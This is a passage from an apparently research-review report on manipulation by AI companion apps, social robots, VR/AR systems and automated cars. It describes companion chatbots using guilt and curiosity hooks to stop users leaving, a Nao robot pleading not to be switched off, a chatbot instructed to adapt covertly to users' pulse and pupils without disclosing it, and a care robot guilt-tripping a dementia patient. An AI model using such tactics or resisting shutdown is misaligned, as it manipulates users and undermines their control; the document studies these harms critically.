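| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Pressure to respond | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Fear of missing out | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
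| Restraint | Jessie grabs the user's arm | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Jessie carries on as before | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

All five tactics kept people talking for longer. The most successful one hinted at something Jessie hadn't yet said, and curiosity explained much of its effect. Anger made people write more, often to object, but neither anger, guilt nor enjoyment explained why they stayed longer. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which participants had answered a manipulative reply. A company that measured only messages would count all of these as successes, even though about three quarters of these participants repeated that they wanted to leave. 43% were polite about it, and one kept reassuring Jessie that she had been "more than enough".

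In another experiment, 1,137 people each read one of the exchanges. They rated every tactic as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. The neglect and restraint messages also made them more inclined to quit the app and warn others about it, but the fear-of-missing-out message did neither. Companies that dropped only the tactics that annoy customers would therefore keep the fear-of-missing-out message, which works best.

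These results partly support the view of Susser and colleagues that an open guilt trip is usually a failed attempt at manipulation. People stayed less than half as long after the obvious plea not to abandon Jessie as they did after the hint of a secret, but they still stayed 26 seconds longer than after a neutral goodbye.

The effects were small in absolute terms, since even the best tactic added less than a minute and a half. Participants had also only just met Jessie. In a third experiment, with 1,160 people, the fear-of-missing-out message worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, which suggests that appeals to curiosity can work without an established relationship. Appeals to guilt might depend on one, but these experiments couldn't test that over the long term because no participant had known the companion for a year.

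### Loneliness and dependence

In short experiments, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person did, according to *do ai companions make loneliness worse?* (Moen, 2026). Moen writes for a company that makes an app, but De Freitas and colleagues also cite their own earlier experiments in which companions relieved loneliness, apparently because people felt heard.

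The longer-term evidence is less favourable. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. People who used chatbots more for company tended to be lonelier later, and lonelier people tended to use chatbots more later. According to the headline of The Star's *Lonely?* (2026), talking to a chatbot will just make readers lonelier, but the study can't establish that. Measuring people repeatedly helps show which change came first, but a third cause, such as a failing marriage, could still increase both loneliness and chatbot use.

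Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. Participants who used it more each day ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and socialised less with other people. But the researchers randomly assigned only the type of conversation and whether it was by text or voice. Participants chose how long to spend on it, so the experiment can't show whether heavy use caused these differences. Gallup also found that young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier, but could not tell whether using AI this way made them lonely or loneliness led them to use it.

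An app could relieve loneliness in the short term and still leave someone lonely in the long term. If Pauline rings her sister because she feels lonely, an app that relieves the feeling every evening may also remove her reason to ring. That would fit the 12-month results, though the study doesn't show that it happened.

Dependence also gives a company power over its users, whether or not they are lonely. In Elon University's survey of 1,000 people who use AI socially, 24% said they would miss it a lot if they could no longer talk to it about personal matters, and 36% said they would not miss it at all. *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* adds that 11% would rather talk to their AI companion than to friends or family. When Replika removed erotic conversation from its app in 2023, users were so upset that the company posted information about suicide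 prevention. It later restored the feature for people whose relationships had begun before the change. Companies can also charge users to keep a companion they are attached to, or change its personality without asking them.

### Do people do what robots tell them?

The best-known experiments on robots and obedience predate 2020 and used scripted or remotely controlled machines. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, had 85 people, nearly all students, spend about ten minutes with a small humanoid robot called Nao. The participants planned a week of activities with it and answered questions about their tastes. A researcher then told them over a loudspeaker that they could switch it off if they liked. The robot begged about half of them not to and said it was scared it would "not brighten up again".

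Of the 43 people who heard the plea, 13 left the robot on, compared with 1 of the 42 who did not hear it. Those who switched it off despite the plea hesitated for 10 seconds on average, compared with 4.7 seconds for those who heard no plea. Some of the people who left it on said they felt sorry for it or didn't want to act against its will. Others were curious about what would happen next or afraid of pressing the wrong thing. People the robot had chatted and joked with beforehand weren't significantly more likely to leave it on. So a single sentence had a clear effect on people who barely knew the robot, though most still switched it off.

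*It was Tragic* (2025), a study of how people react when a robot shuts down, cites a 2024 experiment in which people who liked robots were more likely to obey a request not to switch one off. Participants in the 2025 study interpreted even a standard shutdown very negatively.

Children and adults can respond differently to pressure from robots. *Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) adapted the psychologist Solomon Asch's conformity test, in which people say which of three lines matches another. The right answer is obvious, but the rest of the group sometimes gives the same wrong answer first. In the adult experiment, 20 people answered alone, 20 answered after three other people and 20 answered after three Nao robots. Adults were less accurate when they answered after other people, but not when they answered after robots. The researchers then tested 43 children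 aged seven to nine, 21 alone and 22 with the robots. When the robots were wrong, the children with them made more mistakes than the children tested alone, and 74% of the robot group's mistakes on those questions matched the robots' answer.

The children may have seen the robots as speaking for the adult who had brought them, and the study had no comparison group of children with human peers. Bielefeld University's *Children Put on by Robots* (2018) suggests that adults may have ignored the robots because the robots were only about 60 centimetres tall.

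Adults seem more open to a robot's influence when they are unsure of the answer. *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, by Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech, describes a simulated fire in which everyone in the main experiment followed a guide robot. A hidden researcher steered the robot, which pointed people to an exit at the back instead of the marked doorway they had come in by. In some trials, an experimenter had even told people that the robot had broken down. But in earlier computer simulations without realistic smoke or alarms, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. The researchers suspect that people treat the robot as an authority in an emergency, when they have little time to think.

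In *Sense and Sensibility* (González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 2025), 40 Swedish high-school students discussed eight statements about electric circuits with a talking robot head. The robot gave four arguments for each answer, and on two of the easier statements it argued for the wrong one. Students initially disagreed with the robot 139 times, and in 117 of those cases they switched to its answer. They switched in 37 of 39 cases on the hardest statements, and in 34 of 45 cases when the robot was wrong. Students who used language models more were more likely to accept the wrong answers. The robot was more convincing when it sounded certain than when it sounded unsure, so honest expressions of doubt might reduce overtrust.

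Uncertainty may not be the whole explanation, because these students heard arguments, whereas Vollmer's participants only heard answers. The experiment also didn't present the same arguments on a screen or through a teacher, so it can't separate the effect of the robot from that of the reasoning. Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues (2025) used no arguments in *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* They asked 17 adults to choose words for ambiguous pictures, and when two robots both disagreed with a person, the person switched in about one trial in four. Their review of earlier research lists studies in which adults conformed to groups of robots and others in which they didn't. In one study, adults didn't follow the robots even when the answer was unclear.

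All these robots followed scripts or were controlled by hidden operators. No one seems to have published replications of the switching-off, line-judging and evacuation experiments using robots run by language models. The closest work, *Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots* (2025), is a preliminary study of how Pepper, a humanoid robot, persuaded people when run by a language model. Participants mostly liked talking to it and found its voice and gestures effective. It complimented them whether or not they did what it suggested, much like a sycophantic chatbot. A robot run by a language model could respond to a person's particular reasons for switching it off or refusing a pill, which Horstmann's Nao could not do, so the old results may underestimate how much current robots can influence people. But they may also overestimate it, because people were less used to talking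 machines in 2018.

### The argument that care robots deceive

In *In the Hands of Machines?* (2006), Robert Sparrow and Linda Sparrow argue that giving older people robots for companionship is unethical. Their argument, together with Robert Sparrow's earlier work on robot pets, goes roughly like this:

1. A robot companion benefits someone in a significant way only if they believe, at some level, that it cares about them.
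2. The robot doesn't care about anyone.
3. So the benefit depends on a false belief.
4. People who make or supply robots for this benefit encourage the false belief.
5. Encouraging a false belief of this kind is wrong, even if it makes the person happier.
6. So making or supplying robots for this benefit is wrong.

Premise 5 relies on a view about what makes a life go well. Most people want their friends to like them, and would not be content with friends who only pretended to. If that's right, a woman whose robot makes her feel loved lacks something she wants, even if she never finds out that it doesn't love her.

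Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey reach a narrower conclusion. In *Granny and the Robots* (2012), they list deception among several risks of robot care, along with less human contact and treating old people like children. In a 2021 paper, they argue that a robot can deceive someone by creating a false belief, even if nobody intended it to. They consider such deception wrong when it causes harm. For example, if Pauline's daughter visits less because the robot seems to be good company, Pauline is worse off whatever the manufacturer intended. Their argument doesn't need premise 5, but it does need evidence of harm, which the studies of loneliness only partly provide.

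One reply rejects premise 1. People cry at films without believing that the characters exist, and a woman can enjoy stroking Paro while knowing that it is a machine, so nobody is deceived. Berzuk and colleagues answer that people may respond socially to a robot even when they know what it is. Horstmann's participants support them, since the students presumably knew that Nao was a machine, and some still felt sorry for it. But this answer changes the complaint from deception to manipulation. A person who feels guilty about disappointing a robot, though she knows it has no feelings, has no false belief about it. She may still have been manipulated, as Janice was by her father's open guilt trip.

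Another reply is that there is some pretence but comfort can justify it, which denies premise 5. Dementia carers already face this choice. Telling a widow that her husband died can make her grieve every day as if for the first time, so when she asks where he is, some carers say he is out. If that is acceptable, a robot seal that calms her seems acceptable too. The comparison is strongest when the pretence is for her benefit and no better comfort is available. It is weaker when a care home buys robots because they cost less than staff, and weaker still when the robot uses her affection to sell her something.

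The philosopher John Danaher questions whether most of this is deception at all. In *Robot Betrayal* (2020), he distinguishes three kinds:

- External state deception misleads someone about the outside world, as when a robot says that the doctor is waiting.
- Superficial state deception suggests that the robot has a feeling or ability that it lacks, as when it says that it is worried.
- Hidden state deception conceals something the robot really has or does. Berzuk and colleagues mention a robot that closes its eyes while it goes on recording through cameras elsewhere on its body.

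Danaher holds that superficial state deception is usually not deception in a troubling sense. We judge whether other people care about us by how they behave, and he thinks we should apply the same standard to robots. He considers hidden state deception the most serious kind, because it can amount to betrayal.

The claim about superficial states is hard to accept for current companion apps. Danaher's own standard requires them to behave consistently like a friend, and many fail it by using a farewell to extend the session. Still, his distinction usefully draws attention to what a robot conceals. Pauline probably knows that her robot isn't really worried about her, but she is much less likely to know that a supplement company pays for the robot's suggestions, which she would need to know to protect herself.

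### A man with dementia and his tablets

Walter is 84 and has moderate dementia. His doctor has prescribed a daily tablet for high blood pressure, and his daughter has bought a robot that reminds him to take it. If the robot explains what the tablet is for, and Walter can follow the explanation and takes the tablet, this is rational persuasion. One morning he refuses. The robot lowers its head and says it will worry about him all day, and Walter takes the tablet.

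Whether a person with dementia has consented depends partly on their condition at the time. In England, for example, people have the legal capacity to make a decision if they can understand the relevant information, remember it for long enough, weigh it and communicate their decision. Someone with dementia may be able to do this in the morning but not in the evening, or when deciding whether to take a pill but not whether to have an operation.

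If Walter can weigh the decision, his refusal should stand unless someone gives him a reason to change his mind. The robot instead gave him a reason to comfort it. He swallowed the tablet willingly, but that is poor evidence that he consented to treatment, because his choice had little to do with his blood pressure.

If he can't weigh the decision, he can't validly consent or refuse, and someone else has to decide what is best for him. The plea then doesn't override a decision he was able to make, but it may still distress him. His refusal also still matters as evidence, because the tablets may be making him dizzy and he may be unable to explain this. Waiting half an hour and offering the tablet again with his tea might work just as well, without making him feel guilty.

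When his dementia was mild, Walter could have agreed to be talked round if he later refused his tablets. That would have been sensible, and it would answer much of the objection. But his agreement would cover this robot only if he had known roughly how it would persuade him. The reply that nobody need be fooled also fails for him, because even if his daughter tells him every morning that the robot is a machine, he may have forgotten by lunchtime.

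A nurse could use the same words. If she really will worry all day, she isn't deceiving him, but she is still using guilt to overcome his refusal, and most definitions of manipulation would apply equally to her and the robot. The important differences are in what happens next. She can notice that Walter is unsteady on his feet and ring the doctor. She is answerable to her employer and her profession, and she has other patients to see, so she can't plead with him for an hour. But a robot could stop after one reminder and report his refusal to a nurse, and it would never lose its temper. Some patients might find it easier to say no to a robot than to a nurse in uniform.

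Now suppose the manufacturer earns a fee for every tablet Walter takes. He hears the same plea, and the process harm is no greater than before, but the robot now has an incentive to plead at different times. A robot designed around his health should stop when the doctor withdraws the prescription or when Walter says he feels faint, while one designed around the fee would earn the manufacturer more by continuing. His daughter could test this by telling the robot that he feels faint. If it still coaxes him, it is indifferent to his reasons in Klenk's sense, even on mornings when the tablet is good for him.

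A nurse who earned a fee per tablet would have the same conflict of interest, and her employer would probably forbid the fee. The robot's fee is easier to hide because nothing in its voice or manner would reveal it. Telling Walter about the fee might not help him, since he would have to remember it and allow for it each time the robot lowered its head. His daughter could use the information to choose a different robot or turn the pleading off.

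## Virtual and augmented reality

A virtual reality headset replaces what its user sees, and augmented reality adds to it. The device also tracks the user's movements so that it can redraw the view when they turn their head. Even basic headsets record the position and angle of the head and both hands 60 to 144 times a second, and some also track the eyes. The system that generates the scene can therefore measure a person's reaction almost at once and change the scene in response. The EU's AI Act mentions virtual reality as a technology that could make manipulation easier.

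### Rosenberg's feedback loop

Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-Powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, compares the danger to a thermostat. A thermostat measures the temperature of a house, compares it with a target and switches the heater on or off. In the comparison, the person takes the place of the house and a sponsor sets the target, such as buying a particular car. An AI system then follows four steps:

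1. It tries to influence the person.
2. It detects how the person reacts.
3. It adjusts its tactics to the reaction.
4. It repeats the first three steps to get as close to the target as it can.

Rosenberg imagines a man wearing augmented reality glasses in a coffeehouse. While he looks away, the system adds a lifelike couple at the next table. They chat, and he thinks he is overhearing strangers. After a while they mention how happy they are with their new car. If his attention rises when they talk about the engine, they say more about it.

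Nobody has shown all of this working together, and the lifelike couple is a prediction, but simple feedback loops already exist. *Identifying Manipulative Advertising Techniques in XR Through Scenario Construction* (Mhaidli and Schaub, 2021) mentions a virtual reality horror game, *Bring to Light*, that uses a heart-rate sensor to detect when players are most scared and changes the game accordingly.

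The comparison with a thermostat is imperfect because a thermostat responds to a direct measurement of temperature, while pupil size is only an indirect sign of how much someone wants a car. Pupils also widen in dim light. The system can detect that the man reacted, but it has to guess what the reaction means and what to say next. If it guesses either badly, the loop adds little to an ordinary sales pitch.

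### What movement and gaze reveal

Software can recognise people by their movement alone. In *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users*, Nair, Guo and colleagues (2023) used recordings of 55,541 people playing *Beat Saber*, a game in which players slice blocks in time to music. After training on five minutes of movement per person, their software identified the right player 94.33% of the time from 100 seconds of new movement, and 73.20% of the time from ten seconds. A random guess would be right about once in 55,000 tries. The training and test recordings came from different playing sessions, so the software could not rely on where someone had stood on a particular day. But the method needs an earlier recording of the person, and all the data came from one game.

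Knowing a person's traits is more useful for influencing them than knowing their identity. Nair, Rack and colleagues surveyed 1,006 *Beat Saber* players and tried to predict their answers from their head and hand movements (*Inferring Private Personal Attributes of Virtual Reality Users*, 2023). For each of 50 traits, the software chose between two groups, such as old and young, so random guessing would be right half the time. The software did better than chance on 41 traits. It was right about height for 87% of players, age for 78%, income for 69%, sex for 63%, whether they had any mental disability for 63%, and political orientation for 58%.

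The last figure means 58 correct answers out of 100, when guessing would give about 50. An advertiser who used these predictions to choose political messages would often send the wrong one. Some other results may come from age, since older players are more likely to be married or employed. For traits such as height, the researchers also usually left out people near the middle, which makes prediction easier. The study shows that movement data contains personal information, but not that a headset can build a reliable profile from one game. Combining several applications and sensors would probably improve the predictions.

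Gaze data also shows what caught someone's attention. A shopping site records which products Pauline clicked on, but an eye tracker in a virtual shop could also record the ones she looked at twice and left on the shelf. This would help a system with the second step of Rosenberg's loop by linking a reaction to a particular object.

*Deep Motion Masking for Secure, Usable, and Scalable Real-Time Anonymization* (2023) proposes disguising users' movement data while they play. This could protect them from other players, but whoever runs the masking software would still have the original data.

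### A chatbot that reads the pulse

Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, came closest to testing the whole loop. In virtual reality, 24 people each had four spoken conversations with a chatbot that argued against one of their opinions. In two of the conversations, the chatbot received data on the person's heart rate and pupil size at every turn, with instructions to work out the person's state, choose a tone to suit it and never mention the signals. Participants didn't know during the first two conversations that the chatbot could receive this data.

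In those first two conversations, people rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with the sensor data and 2.33 without it. Across all four, opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the data (53%) and 12 of 46 without it (26%).

The differences are large for such a small study, but the sensor data may not explain them, because when the researchers removed the data, they also removed the instructions to think about the person's state and adapt. In a preliminary test, judges saw signs of emotional adaptation in 99.6% of judgements when the model had both data and instructions, 15.1% when it had only the instructions and 2.8% when it had only the data. The combination clearly changed what the chatbot wrote, but the judges did not assess whether it had identified anyone's emotions correctly.

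The chatbot also asked fewer questions when it had the data, with an average of 68% of its replies containing a question mark, compared with 92% without it. People may simply be more persuaded by a chatbot that states its case than by one that keeps questioning them. Giving the chatbot another person's heart rate would be a good test. If it persuaded people just as well, the difference couldn't come from reading their reactions.

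The experiment gives some support to the first three steps of Rosenberg's loop in conversations of six to eight minutes. It didn't test whether a system could learn over weeks which tactics work on a particular person.

### Avatars that copy or resemble the user

A virtual character can copy a person's movements more precisely than a human can. In *Digital Chameleons* (Bailenson and Yee, 2005), a character presented an argument while either repeating the listener's head movements four seconds later or replaying another participant's. Listeners found the copying character more persuasive and rated it more favourably. They could not consciously detect the copying, and the researchers thought digital mimicry could be used to manipulate people, according to the British Psychological Society.

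Later results are weaker. In *Testing the relationship between mimicry, trust and rapport in virtual reality conversations*, Hale and Hamilton (2016) first found that 50 people felt slightly more rapport with avatars that copied them, but didn't trust those avatars more. They published their plan for a second experiment before running it with 40 people. This time copying had no significant effect on liking, rapport, trust, or how often people followed an avatar's advice in a maze. Neither experiment exactly repeated Bailenson and Yee's test of persuasion, but together they suggest that mimicry is an unreliable way to win people over. *The Reverse Chameleon Effect* reports that mimicry can even have negative social effects when the mimic moves the same hand as the other person instead of mirroring them.

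The evidence on faces comes from photographs, not headsets. In *Facial similarity between voters and candidates causes influence*, Bailenson, Iyengar and colleagues (2008) blended politicians' faces with those of individual voters. Across three studies with over 1,000 voters, people based their preferences partly on the resemblance. The resemblance mattered most to people who didn't know the candidate well or weren't firmly committed to a party, and none of the people it influenced could tell that the picture was a blend, according to Stanford University.

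Resemblance might also weaken people's tendency to discount advice from someone who stands to gain from it. The National Communication Association's *Are People More Easily Persuaded by Those Whose Faces Resemble Their Own?* describes an experiment with 94 students in which a self-interested speaker lost no influence if the speaker's face shared features with the listener's. If this holds in virtual reality, telling Pauline that a supplement company pays for an avatar might help her less when the avatar looks like one of her relatives. Rosenberg wants the law to ban avatars that copy a user's features.

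The user's own avatar can also affect how she behaves, which researchers call the Proteus effect. *Learning Empathy Through Virtual Reality* describes the first experiments, in which people with attractive avatars revealed more about themselves and people with tall avatars negotiated more confidently. The negotiation experiment had 50 students, according to *Conducting online virtual environment experiments with uncompensated, unsupervised samples*.

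Martin Coesel, Biancardi and Buisine (2024), in *A theoretical review of the Proteus effect*, consider the effect robust but note that very few studies have examined what causes it. The effect doesn't always go in the expected direction. *Conversational Agents and Avatars for Cardiometabolic Risk Factors and Lifestyle-Related Behaviors* reports a study in which people with ordinary avatars moved more than people with very muscular ones. Still, a virtual car showroom could give customers short avatars before they discuss the price. Customers would see their avatar's height but might not know that it could affect how they bargain.

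### Walking in a curve without noticing

Redirected walking lets people explore a large virtual space in a small room. The software slowly rotates the scene as someone walks, and she corrects for the rotation without realising it. She thinks she is walking straight ahead, but her real path is part of a circle. If the circle has radius *r*, then after walking a distance *d* she has drifted sideways by

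$$r\left(1 - \cos\frac{d}{r}\right).$$

*Exploring Perception-Based Techniques for Redirected Walking in VR* (2025) lists several estimates of the smallest circle people can be steered along without noticing. One experiment put the radius at 22 metres, and another at 6.41 metres. Over a five-metre walk, a person would drift about 57 centimetres on the first circle and about 1.85 metres on the second, which could take them through a different door.

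Software can also make a user's turn look larger or smaller than it is. In one experiment cited in *On Rotation Gains Within and Beyond Perceptual Limitations for Seated VR* (2022), people did not reliably notice the difference while the virtual turn was between 0.64 and 1.24 times the real one. Someone who turned 90 degrees might therefore see the scene turn by as little as 58 degrees or as much as 112. Other experiments found narrower ranges, and one had only ten participants. *ARC* (2021) finds no general consensus on the limits, partly because the point at which people notice seems to differ greatly from person to person.

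Redirected walking does not fit definitions of manipulation well. The software gives the walker a false belief about where her body is going, but it does not change her reasons for going forward, which may be good. This is closer to deception, though it becomes part of a manipulation if someone uses it to lead her past a shop.

For *The Dark Side of Perceptual Manipulations in Virtual Reality* (2022), Tseng, Khamis and colleagues asked eight researchers and designers to imagine how such manipulations could injure people. From the 19 scenarios, Tseng and colleagues identified two main types of attack. "Puppetry" steers part of the user's body, for example towards a staircase. "Mismatching" exploits differences between virtual and real objects. A system might show a chair that isn't there, hide an open window or make a bystander look like a zombie that the player is supposed to fight.

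To show that such an attack was feasible, they built a game with three virtual steps and one real one. The game normally redirects players so that each virtual step lines up with the real one, but sometimes it stops redirecting them and they step where there is no real step. The demonstration shows that published techniques are enough to build one, but it isn't evidence that anyone has used such an attack on the public.

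### Advertising scenarios and actual advertising

Mhaidli and Schaub wrote seven scenarios about manipulative advertising in extended reality and identified five techniques from them. The table pairs an example of each technique with the closest real practice described in their paper.

| Technique | Scenario | Nearest real practice |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading previews | An app makes a sofa look brighter in the customer's living room than it really is | Furniture companies offer previews of this kind, and advertisers have long doctored photographs |
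| Artificial emotions | A thrilling virtual reality game persuades a teenager to join the army | The US Army has recruited through ordinary video games |
| Targeting people when they are vulnerable | Glasses detect hunger from sweat and direct the wearer past a fast-food restaurant | *Pokémon Go* drew players to partner restaurants with prizes, without measuring hunger |
| Emotional manipulation through personal data | A copy of a woman's brother talks her into a bad investment | Fraudsters impersonate relatives by other means |
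| Distorting reality | Glasses put a company's logo on passers-by's T-shirts | Phone apps add brand logos to the user's surroundings |

Mhaidli and Schaub stress that little is known about whether the scenarios will come true or how they would affect people. A later paper, *Intriguing, Concerning, and Questioning the Impact on Immersion* (Mhaidli, Fidan and Schaub, 2025), looks at existing advertising. The problems it describes include advertisements that spoil the experience or that users can't avoid, privacy risks, physical harm and manipulation. Some of these are familiar from television and the web. But research that relies on users' own accounts will tend to miss the most covert advertising, because people can't describe an advertisement they mistook for part of the scenery.

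### Smart glasses and the people nearby

Rosenberg distinguishes smart glasses, which add notes to a person's view, from "true" augmented reality, in which the brain accepts virtual objects as part of the surroundings. Meta's Ray-Ban glasses are of the first kind. They can't show a convincing virtual couple at the next table, but their AI assistant can respond to what the wearer sees and hears. The assistant could therefore speak a paid suggestion just as the wearer looks at a shop window.

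Headsets that show the real room can also place virtual characters in it. In an experiment in *Emotional Expression in Persuasion by Quadruped Virtual Agents* (2026), a virtual dog on the floor turned its body and attention towards a real rubbish bin. A dog like this can suggest what to do without making a claim the person could check.

The interaction can also affect bystanders who take no part in it. The glasses may record their faces and conversations without their agreement, and could change how they look to the user. In the T-shirt scenario, the user gets a false impression of how popular a brand is, and passers-by advertise the brand by appearing in clothes they didn't choose.

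In a more serious scenario from Mhaidli and Schaub, a politician's campaign pays for software that removes homeless people and closed shops from the wearer's view, so that the economy seems to be doing well. The process harm falls on the wearer, whose judgement is based on a false picture. Much of the outcome harm could fall on the homeless people whom voters no longer see, and they can't protect themselves by taking off glasses that someone else is wearing.

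### Knowing that the scene is artificial

Influence in virtual reality can be covert even though users know that everything they see is artificial, because covertness, as Susser and colleagues define it, depends on whether people are aware of the influence. Hale and Hamilton's participants knew they were dealing with avatars, but only 1 of 26 noticed when an avatar copied them after three seconds, compared with 11 of 36 when the delay was one second. A designer could therefore make the same influence harder to notice by lengthening the delay.

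Telling people about the sensors may not be enough either. Halfway through their experiment, Wei and colleagues told participants that the chatbot could read their heart rate and pupils. The difference in rated persuasiveness between conversations with and without the data then shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33, but there was no clear evidence that the difference in how far opinions moved also shrank. Everyone heard about the sensors at the same point, so tiredness or practice could also explain the change in ratings. Even participants who knew about the sensors couldn't tell which sentences the chatbot had changed because of them.

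Comparing experiences with other users may not help, because people in the same virtual room can see different things. *Transformed social interaction, augmented gaze, and social influence in immersive virtual environments* studies software that can make a speaker seem to look directly at every listener at once. Each listener could think the speaker was paying special attention to her.

Rosenberg proposes that virtual products placed as advertisements should glow or shimmer, and that AI salespeople should name their sponsor. These disclosures would reveal that the couple in the coffeehouse are advertising. They would help less with brighter lighting in an expensive aisle or an avatar that nods at the right moment, because the lighting and the nod aren't separate objects that can be labeled.

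He also wants to ban the feedback loop when its purpose is persuasion. In an essay for CEPA, a policy institute, he includes spoken reactions in the ban. That would cover any chatbot that answers a user's objections to persuade her, but answering objections also makes a conversation useful. A narrower ban could cover only signals that people don't choose to send, such as pupil size. It would still allow games and training programs to respond to these signals for purposes other than persuasion.

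Wei and colleagues suggest letting users inspect how a system adapts to them and switch to a mode without sensing. Users could then compare that mode with the adapted version. But the headset in their experiment was the same whether or not the chatbot received the sensing data, so users would have to trust the company that the switch worked.

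## Self-driving and driver-assisted cars

People in a moving car can't leave it as easily as they can take off a headset. A driver may have to supervise the car while software steers, whereas a robotaxi passenger only rides. Cars also influence people outside them, such as other drivers and pedestrians, who never chose to deal with these cars and usually know nothing about the software.

The engineering body SAE International grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must constantly watch the road. At Level 3, the driver can look away in certain conditions, such as a motorway jam, but must take over when prompted. At Level 4, the car needs no driver within its permitted area. Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4, and the company was deploying them in 15 US cities by August 2026, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster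 than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

### Planning around another driver's reaction

Self-driving software traditionally treated other cars as moving obstacles. It predicted where they would go and stayed out of their way, so in heavy traffic it might never merge. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) describes a planner that accounts for how other drivers will respond to the car.

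Let *x*₀ be the present positions and speeds of both cars, *u*_R the robot car's steering and acceleration over the next few moments, and *u*_H the human driver's. *R*_R and *R*_H measure how well things turn out for each of them. For every plan the car could follow, the software first predicts the human's best response:

$$u_H^*(x_0, u_R) = \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(x_0, u_R, u_H)$$

It then chooses the plan that works out best for the car, given that response:

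$$u_R^* = \arg\max_{u_R} R_R\big(x_0, u_R, u_H^*(x_0, u_R)\big)$$

The car carries out the first step of the plan, observes what happens and plans again. In *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, Dragan (2017) explains that the model assumes people take the car's plan as fixed and do the best they can given that plan. The researchers estimated *R*_H from recorded driving in a simulator.

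Suppose the car wants to move into the next lane, where a woman is driving slightly behind it. The scores below are invented.

| The car | The woman | Car's score | Her score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | Keeps her speed | 0 | 0 |
| Edges in | Brakes a little | 3 | −1 |
| Edges in | Keeps her speed | −1,000 | −1,000 |

If the software predicts that she will keep her speed, the car waits. The new planner predicts that she will brake, because losing 1 is better than losing 1,000, so the car edges in and scores 3.

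If she is looking at her phone, the prediction is wrong. If *p* is the probability that she doesn't react, edging in is worthwhile only if 3(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p* > 0, so *p* must be below about 0.3%. The car therefore benefits from finding out whether she is paying attention. In Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues' *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (2018), the car can test drivers, for example by inching forward at an intersection to see whether it can go. A simulated car in *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) tests how fast a driver wants to travel, then slows down in front of fast drivers until they change lanes.

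Sadigh and colleagues tested the 2016 planner on ten licensed drivers in a simulator. When the car was penalized for the human's speed, it pulled in front of the drivers, and they slowed down. When its reward depended on the human's position on the road, it blocked two lanes, and they moved over. At an intersection, it backed up slightly, and more of the drivers went first. The drivers' behavior only roughly matched the predictions, and nobody was at risk in the simulator.

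In these tests, the researchers explicitly rewarded the car for its effect on the driver. But the car also learned to pull in front of a simulated driver when its only goal was to arrive sooner, so a designer can create an incentive to influence people without mentioning them in the reward. A later planner, described in *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), found a "tailgating" strategy that got the driver in front to change lane.

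Other researchers changed what the car maximises. *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (2018) adds the two drivers' rewards together, and *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) has the car count the inconvenience it causes. Neither change would necessarily stop the car in the example from edging in. The combined score for edging in is 2, which is still higher than the score for waiting, and a courteous car would wait only if it gave the woman's loss more than three times the weight of its own gain.

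### Drivers who learn the car's habits

The planner assumes that people react in the same way every time. *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022) tested this assumption with a simulated car rewarded for slowing people down. Ten people drove with a steering wheel and pedals, and 45 others watched animations online and chose whether to yield or pass. Each person met the car 36 times. Most people yielded at first, but by the end they passed it more often or got further along the road. But online participants rarely yielded at roundabouts even at the start, perhaps because they thought they had right of way.

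The researchers then looked for ways to keep the influence from wearing off. One was to reward the robot for leaving people unsure of its aims:

$$R = R_R + \lambda H(b)$$

Here *b* is the person's belief about whether the robot wants to avoid a collision, *H*(*b*) is how uncertain that belief is, and λ is the weight the designer gives to uncertainty. With only two possibilities, *H* is highest when the person thinks they are equally likely. The team tried this with a drone that crossed the paths of 11 people as they carried blocks across a room. The drone sometimes gave way early and sometimes late, and over 25 crossings it had to back off less than a predictable drone did.

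Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, built a planner that models how people adapt. Twenty people drove alongside a car it controlled 30 times on a simulated highway and 30 times at an intersection. By the end, they had learned to get around two simpler planners, but this one still slowed them down or crossed ahead of them. They also rated it harder to predict. The researchers warn that unregulated influence could do harm, for instance by making drivers more aggressive after cars repeatedly merge in front of them.

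### What happens around real robotaxis

The best evidence from real roads is that people take advantage of robotaxis, or at least treat them differently. In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) used recordings from Waymo's cars to compare 706 cases in which a human driver cut in front of a Waymo with 3,172 in which one cut in front of another human driver. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of a Waymo and 9.57 metres in front of a human driver. The difference remained when they compared only cases with similar speeds.

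People may be exploiting a car that they know will give way, or they may have correctly learned that it brakes reliably. The recordings can't show which. The smaller gaps may be less dangerous than they sound, because the car cutting in was typically going about 7 km/h faster than the Waymo and so pulling away from it. Gaps under five metres were rarer in front of Waymos (9.1% against 14.4%).

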